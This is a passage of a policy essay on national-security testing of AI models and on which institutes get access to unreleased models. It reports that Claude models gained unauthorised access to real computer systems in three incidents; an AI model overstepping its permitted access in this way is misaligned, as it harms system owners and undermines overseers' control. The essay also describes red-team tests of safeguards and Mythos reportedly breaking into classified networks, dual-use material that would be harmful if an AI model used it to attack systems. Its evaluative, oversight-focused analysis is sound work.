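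The NSF has chosen a similar test. From the 2027 fiscal year, it plans to stop funding research with organisations on certain US government lists, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). The Defense Department has its own list. Congress has told the department to notify people it suspects of knowingly working with a listed organisation and to set up an appeals process, according to AAU, an association of research universities. A researcher can leave a listed organisation or contest a mistake, but she can't change where she was born. Lists also have gaps, because a hostile government can use an organisation that is not yet listed.

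Checks can also depend on the project, so that only the most dangerous tests require a clearance. A researcher studying how a model resists training, for example, might need access to the model's internals but not to secret information. Project-based checks take more work than a single rule, because somebody has to judge each proposal and notice if the project changes. In the earlier example, they would raise the number of people admitted from 24 to 81.

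For the projects in between, a broker could use a supervised secure room. The researcher would leave her phone outside and work on a computer with no internet connection or working ports. The system would record every query, and staff would check her notes before she took them out. She could study a model with reduced safeguards, or even its internal states, with little chance of copying it. She could still memorise a dangerous answer, so the room is better suited to experiments on safeguards than to tests that produce weapons instructions.

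Deemed-export rules can still apply in a secure room. A foreign visitor who studies controlled technology on a screen may be treated in law as having received it even if she takes nothing home, although the bureau has said that seeing an item briefly need not count. A broker in the United States would have to settle this with the bureau before her visit, preferably by getting a licence that names the people and the project. Otherwise, a letter like the one of 12 June could end her experiment halfway through.

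The White House may be open to such arrangements. In August 2026 it published a science strategy that combines new protections for American research with a promise to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security, according to Graham's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the White House had complained that global talent "undercuts American workers".

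## Classified model tests with nuclear and intelligence agencies

Clearance rules keep out many good researchers, so supporters of security housing need to show what cleared testers can do that others cannot. Nuclear weapons are their best example. Anthropic wrote in its system card (the test report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests itself. It leaves them to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that runs the nuclear-weapons programme.

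### Why a company cannot grade nuclear answers

A physicist without a clearance who asks a model about a problem in bomb design may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a convincing but wrong one. She can check the parts that follow from textbook physics. But the facts needed to check the rest may be Restricted Data, which the law presumes secret, and in that case a specialist who knows them isn't allowed to tell her whether the model was right.

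Testing can also give away secrets. If a weapons designer asks a follow-up question about one sentence and ignores the next, the choice may reveal which one matters. The test therefore needs a tester with a security clearance and a computer that can lawfully hold classified material.

In April 2024 NNSA specialists began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The specialists later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June, and planned to continue until February 2025. At least some of this testing therefore came too late to affect that model's release.

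To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic's engineers may learn roughly how well a model did but not which answers were dangerous. The public learns even less, because Anthropic does not publish the results.

### How secret knowledge became a classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It works much like an email spam filter. The agency could not hand over its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they built the classifier without doing either:

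1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They used what they had learned to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern the development of a nuclear weapon. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results.
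5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The link to security agencies made the most difference in writing the list of subjects. A team without security clearances could write one from public books, but it would have trouble telling the subjects that matter to a weapons builder from the dead ends.

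In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts. It labelled the other 5.2% as harmless, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It flagged none of the harmless prompts and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* adds that the test set had more than 300 prompts. From these figures a reader can work out roughly how many were harmless. The classifier made mistakes only on worrying prompts, so if *p* is the share of prompts that were worrying:

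0.052 × *p* = 0.038, which gives *p* ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300, about 220 prompts would be worrying and only about 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would have a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 80. Real users presumably have far more harmless conversations about nuclear subjects than dangerous ones, and a 2% error rate would wrongly flag 2,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations. Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier.

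Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged some users who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, corrected these mistakes. The classifier also correctly flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real users.

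Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, dismisses the project as security theatre. According to the AI Now Institute, she argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a model cannot simply repeat secrets it was never given. But it might still help by collecting scattered public facts or correcting a user's calculations, and a user could paste in material that was not in its training data. The NNSA's results would show how much the model helps in these ways, but outsiders cannot see them.

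Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Independent researchers therefore know how the two sides worked together and how well the classifier did on one small test. They cannot repeat the test because they do not have the list or the prompts. Withholding the list is reasonable because it could help people avoid the classifier.

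### Nuclear laboratories as testers and as customers

The Energy Department's laboratories deal with AI developers in two easily confused ways. A laboratory can test whether a model would help an attacker and tell the developer what it finds. Its scientists can also use the model for their own work, in which case they need not report anything about safety.

Developers supply tools in most of the partnerships they have announced. In January 2025 OpenAI said it would give about 15,000 scientists access to its latest models and install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would use the models to protect the power grid from cyberattacks, look for new disease treatments, and work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and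 securing nuclear materials. OpenAI staff with clearances would review some uses and advise on safety.

Anthropic joined the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has since authorised its first cloud system for secret and Restricted Data, developed with Amazon Web Services. The agency intends the system for the Genesis Mission, but its ability to hold Restricted Data might also make it easier to arrange tests of whether AI models are dangerous.

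At least one project is closer to testing models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI mentions working with Los Alamos to study AI's role in "wet lab" settings, where people handle real biological materials, in an account of its preparations for models with stronger biological abilities. A study like this needs lab benches, volunteers and biosafety rules, all of which a university could provide, and it has no use for Restricted Data.

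Tool partnerships can teach a laboratory a lot about what a model does well, but other researchers will learn little from them unless the scientists publish. Like the NSA, laboratories in these partnerships have a reason to want the models to stay available.

In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, which also threatened the NNSA's tests of its models for nuclear danger. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was then available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of the company's technology. The statement did not distinguish the tests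 from scientists' everyday use of Claude. Scientists who lose Claude can switch to another model, but nobody outside the NNSA can easily take over its tests.

CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic fared better. It was renegotiated and was still in place in May. It may have helped that CAISI is part of a civilian department, but the administration may simply have wanted to know what Anthropic's new models could do.

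### The Mythos exercise

American intelligence agencies and Anthropic were using Mythos to test sensitive government systems for weaknesses. They worked through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and large technology companies try to secure critical software against the kind of attacks Mythos makes possible.

The two public accounts of the results differ. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. An anonymous official who later spoke to AP said only that Mythos had found flaws within hours. Warner may have simplified what he heard, or the official may have wanted to make the results sound less alarming. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

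If Mythos only found flaws, the agencies had a list of repairs to make, but if it broke in, a foreign service with a similar model might be able to do the same. The speed is also hard to interpret without knowing how long human specialists would have taken or whether they already knew about the flaws.

An open broker could not have run this exercise, because nobody would let it search classified networks. Cleared staff at the agencies tested a leading model on real targets and presumably received a list of flaws to fix. Other researchers had only one sentence from a senator and a partial correction from an unnamed official. Without endangering anything, the agencies could also have published the number of systems they tested, how human testers compared with the model, and what share of the flaws they had since repaired.

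Researchers can study a model's general hacking ability without classified networks. AISI's Zero Energy test used a simulated network, so AISI could publish detailed results.

### What CAISI and AISI obtained from developers

In 2025 both institutes got deep access while they belonged to civilian departments. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company provided:

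- models with some of their guardrails removed
- unreleased versions of its safeguards
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the reasoning traces of the models that monitor conversations.

OpenAI also switched off some protections, including account bans, so AISI could examine the parts of the system separately. The teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, rule enforcement and classifier training.

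CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and software on a person's behalf, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with documents about the design of its safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers. The teams were in contact every day during critical periods. Anthropic fixed several weaknesses, and after one discovery it restructured its safeguards to address a class of attacks, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

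Both companies credit the institutes' knowledge of national security, which Anthropic says includes intelligence analysis, but neither mentions a classified setting. Security expertise seems to have improved the tests without a security agency running them.

The public learned about this work mainly from the companies whose systems were tested. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and NIST directed readers to them. The posts describe the kinds of weakness the testers found and the repairs that followed, which is useful to other developers. OpenAI also reports AISI's view that the company's safeguards became substantially stronger. But neither post compares how often attacks succeeded before and after the repairs, so outsiders have no figures for judging the improvement.

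The White House's classified review of models' hacking ability gives the public less information. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or confirm who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra went through the review because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned it in an interview. He called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers found a flaw, asked for a change or passed the model as it was.

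### Evaluators who do not rely on secret data

Private evaluators can also work with models with their safeguards removed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a trial designed by the consulting firm Deloitte, in which specialists with doctorates had four days to write a plan for a difficult virology task. Those who had the model scored on average 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign.

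Anthropic published the design, the threshold and the scores, so a critic can object that 1.97 is too close to 2 to be reassuring. Nobody can make a similar objection about the nuclear tests, because the same system card gives nuclear and radiological risks one paragraph with no results, compared with more than ten pages for biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks. The NNSA may have continued testing, but readers can no longer tell from the card.

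CAISI also tested Claude Opus 4.5 for biological risks. It had one week and spent at least two or three days of it trying to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic describes what CAISI looked for but not what it found, so readers know less about this test by a civilian government body than about the Deloitte trial.

A test can stay secret even when its results are published. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, tested Claude Opus 5 on unpublished genetic sequences, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Dyno had given one of the tasks to 57 skilled people since 2018, and Anthropic published how the model compared with them. Dyno kept its data private without relying on classification law.

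METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own, seldom needs classified knowledge for its work. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and later said it planned to have METR review them independently. To find out why the models did this, METR needs records of the models' actions and the instructions they received. A security clearance would not give METR access to these records, because they belong to Anthropic.

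METR and other private evaluators depend on the developer for access as much as the government institutes do. Outside evaluators sometimes get only a week with a model, while AISI worked with OpenAI for about three months. AISI's advantage in time and depth may come from its official status, its staff or the trust it has built. OpenAI describes no classified testing in this work, so such testing alone can't explain the advantage.

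### Which questions need classified knowledge

Officials may put a test in a classified setting because the testers need secret facts to judge the answers, because the target is secret, or because the agency running the test normally works in classified settings. Only the first two are good reasons. The table applies this distinction to questions a broker might ask.

| Question | Does judging the answer require secret facts? | What needs protection |
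|---|---|---|
| Would the model help someone design a nuclear weapon? | Yes, for the details that matter most | Transcripts and the grading of individual answers |
| Would it solve the problem that a particular terrorist group is stuck on? | Yes | Intelligence about the group |
| Can it find flaws in a classified network? | The testers need access to the network | The flaws and the network's design |
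| How well can it hack in general? | No | Working attacks on systems people use |
| Can it help a trained biologist with a dangerous procedure? | Usually not | The instructions it gives |
| How often does a safeguard flag harmless conversations? | No | Users' private messages |

An open broker cannot answer the first three questions alone. A civilian broker could coordinate the work and borrow cleared specialists, as CAISI does through the TRAINS Taskforce, but the NNSA would still have to decide what counts as a dangerous nuclear answer.

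Even for nuclear weapons, the overall result may not need the same protection as the transcripts. The NNSA already gives Anthropic high-level metrics and could review whether some are safe to publish. For each model, it might say whether its specialists found that the model gave an attacker significantly more help than a library and a search engine. Publishing a finding that it did not would reveal little and would give Khlaaf's objection some support. If the model did give significantly more help, the agency would have reason to wait until the developer had fixed the problem, but researchers could then learn that there had been one.

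## Does the parent department decide how much access researchers get?

AISI and CAISI both belong to civilian departments, but by late 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing assessments of American models while AISI continued. A civilian parent department therefore doesn't guarantee openness. Comparing three bodies with other arrangements can help show whether the parent department matters at all. A defence secretariat helps steer France's INESIA, Canada's AI Safety Institute belongs to an innovation department, and the EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to models.

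| | UK: AISI | US: CAISSI | France: INESIA | Canada: AI Safety Institute | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office; science and technology department until July 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Defence secretariat and economy ministry steer it jointly | Innovation department | European Commission |
| Security tie | Works with the NCSC, LASR and Dstl | Tests with security agencies; reports informally to the White House | Defence secretariat; cyber-security agency is a member | Sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels | None known |
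| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, or $15 million with a loan | Unclear | C$10 million on average | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's | Drawn from four bodies | Policy office; partners do the research | Over 140, with over 40 on AI safety |
| Unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with major developers | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Unclear | Research and testing agreement with Cohere | Can demand access to evaluate models, mainly once they are on the market |
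| Publication | Regular, including results on American models | No new assessments since July 2026 | Unclear | Guidance, research agenda, some joint test results | Too early to judge |
| Openings for outsiders | Grants and free software | Consortium of about 280 organisations | Inria, a research institute, is a member | Grants to Canadian and foreign experts | Can appoint independent experts |

### Two figures for the American budget

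Congress gives CAISSI $10 million a year, which is the budget the Associated Press reports. The centre can spend about $15 million this year, the figure Transformer reports, because it also has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Once the loan runs out, it can count on only the $10 million from Congress.

AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate Raconteur used in July 2026. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's "almost six times". Without the loan the ratio is 8.8, so the Associated Press' "about one-eighth" is also close.

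Transformer's other claim, that AISI has more than three times the staff, is plausible but harder to check. AISI's own figure of over 100 covers only technical staff. If AISI had 120 people, counted the same way as CAISSI's staff, the claim would imply that CAISSI has fewer than 40. The comparison also leaves out the weapons specialists CAISSI has borrowed from other agencies, and AISI may spend part of its budget on grants to outsiders.

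Congress could narrow the funding gap. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the American centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allow. AISI would still have a little over four times as much. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, more than AISI gets now.

More money would probably buy more tests, but it does not seem to determine who gets access to a model. CAISI signed agreements with five leading developers on a budget not much larger than Canada's. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, yet AISI could not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

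### France's INESIA

France launched INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and its security, on 31 January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, steers it together with the economy ministry. Of the five cases, INESIA comes closest to being housed in a security agency.

INESIA brings together four existing bodies. ANSSI, the national cyber-security agency, belongs to the SGDSN. The other three are civilian. Inria does research in computer science, PEReN helps regulators analyse digital platforms, and LNE is the national testing laboratory. LNE (2025) describes INESIA's purpose as ensuring national security in AI and building public trust. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) also gives trust as the reason for the institute, which it mentions soon after plans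 to hold "AI cafés" for the public across France.

If the parent department decided how open a broker is, INESIA should be the most secretive of the five. Too little is public to tell whether it is. Inria's scientists normally publish their work, and LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics. But LNE doesn't need early access to a frontier model to test a robot that is already on sale, so those evaluations are weak evidence of how open INESIA is. Any agreement INESIA has with a developer would be much better evidence, as would the rule for who approves publication when Inria and ANSSI test a model together.

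### Canada's institute and its signals-intelligence agency

Canada set up its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). The innovation department houses it, but two other organisations carry out most of the research. The National Research Council runs projects the government requests, such as detecting deepfakes and studying the risks of AI agents. CIFAR, a research charity, funds projects that academics propose.

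*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that CIFAR's programme is worth C$27 million. If that comes out of the institute's C$50 million budget, more than half of the budget funds work that academics propose. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026).

The Canadian projects cover a broader range of subjects than those in London or Washington. One of the larger ones deals with AI-generated material in the courts. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes another, which tries to make models fairer to linguistic minorities whose dialects they handle badly. Peter Kyle removed this kind of research, on bias, from AISI's remit. AISI's parent department was also civilian at the time, so the type of parent doesn't explain the difference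 very well. It probably matters more that academics propose the Canadian projects and an academic body chooses among them.

Canada's institute has made much less visible progress on access to models. A senior official told The Logic that, when the institute opened, the government had not decided whether it would test models before release. The institute has since signed an agreement on safety research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian developer.

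The Canadian government got access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to AI minister Evan Solomon in Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's equivalent of GCHQ. Anthropic similarly offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

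Anthropic seems to have chosen who got Mythos by whether they had something to defend. It was offering the model to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important systems. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that about 200 organisations were taking part by then, and Anthropic said they included operators of power, water and health-care systems. A hospital network could therefore get Mythos when a safety institute could not. Neither Canada's Cyber Centre nor ENISA got the model in order to pass it on to researchers. Supporters of security housing could still cite both decisions as evidence that developers trust security bodies with their most sensitive models, though the Canadian example fits this better because ENISA is not an intelligence agency.

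Canadian testers may get closer access to frontier models through Britain. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (October 2026), the two governments promised to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will also share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", meaning those of the intelligence alliance between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A Canadian official seconded to AISI might therefore see a model that the Canadian government cannot get, but a Montreal professor with a CIFAR grant would be unable to read the results.

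### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024 to supervise general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

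AISI and CAISI have no power comparable to the European AI Office's, but that power has limits. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the European market. A developer that releases a model only to chosen American partners probably has no obligations to the AI Office for that model, so AISI can still get access voluntarily months before the AI Office gets it under the Act.

The office also needs people who can use the access. It has more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as badly under-resourced for its job and notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models. The article also cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has hired one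 researcher from AISI. Transformer's earlier report, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, found that it still lacked a head for the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser.

It is too soon to know how often the office will use its powers. Forkast reports that the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 29 August and had fined nobody by early September. If that is right, the office has started by asking for documents, which takes less technical skill than testing a model.

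European rules also give outside researchers the best chances of access of the five, at least on paper. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so an academic could get access even if the developer objected. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to riskier models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Because both provisions come from the Act and its code, AISI could offer the same access from inside the Cabinet Office if Britain passed a similar law.

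### What five cases can show

Too many things differ between these countries to isolate the effect of the parent department. Most leading developers are American, so the US government can pressure them in ways that the Canadian government cannot. The EU has a law, and Britain has more money and long-standing relationships with the companies. Five cases would be too few even if only two or three of these differences mattered.

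The comparison also lacks a well-documented case of a body housed in a security agency. INESIA comes closest, but the least is known about it. One civilian body that was stopped from publishing is enough to refute the claim that a civilian parent department protects publication. But even if all the civilian bodies had published freely, that would not prove that a security agency would have stopped them.

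The five brokers also differ little in what matters most to outside researchers, so there is little for the parent department to explain. None of them seems to run an open scheme through which an academic can apply to use an unreleased model.

Changes within one country are better evidence, because most other things stay the same. In July 2026, Britain moved AISI to a new parent department, closer to the prime minister. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. AISI nevertheless kept publishing, and released its Zero Energy results in December. In the United States, CAISI stopped publishing reports even though it stayed in NIST the whole time.

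The British half of this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Both of AISI's parent departments were civilian, so the move is little evidence of what would happen inside GCHQ. By the end of November, only about four months had passed since the move, and some of the work AISI published in that time must have started under the old department.

AISI did lose some access after the move, but because of a US government request. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked for new models to be held back, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested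 or American testers had already finished with that model.

Being part of GCHQ might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model, which would include GCHQ. For some other models, the White House might have found it harder to leave out GCHQ, which works closely with the NSA. When access returned in October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told The Indian Express that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His warning would apply equally if AISI belonged to an intelligence agency.

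### Control of publication and appointments

The parent department is a poor predictor of how much access researchers get, so it might be better to look at who can stop a report and who can replace the director. This approach works well for the United States, where the White House removed Collin Burns and officials halted the centre's reports.

It works less well for Britain, where politicians have similar powers. On 30 November Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish its directors' letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. That is an unusually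 blunt public warning from a government body, but it also supported the international agreement Burnham was calling for that week, and a letter saying that his own policy was failing might have stayed private.

AISI's senior staff are also close to the prime minister. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI is therefore formally about as exposed to political control as CAISSI. But Burnham wants Britain to lead on AI safety and gains from an institute that publishes, while the Trump administration has shown little interest in reports on American models.

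Control of publication and appointments is a better guide than the parent department to how a broker could be silenced, but it doesn't predict whether anyone will do it. In hindsight, it is too easy to explain the outcome by what the people in charge wanted, so a useful prediction needs facts that outsiders can check beforehand, such as whether the broker may publish without approval, whether its director has a fixed term and whether anyone who blocks a report must give reasons. Neither AISI nor CAISI seems to have any of these protections in law. A director's background seems to matter less, since AISI kept publishing under a former GCHQ official.

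Academics with CIFAR grants are probably the freest to publish of the researchers compared here, since a charity funds them and they choose their own subjects. But the grants don't seem to come with access to unreleased models. Testers at AISI and CAISSI have that access but need their governments' permission to publish what they find. Independent evaluators under the EU's code could have both deep access and the freedom to publish, but only after a model's release, and only if developers don't make them sign away that freedom.
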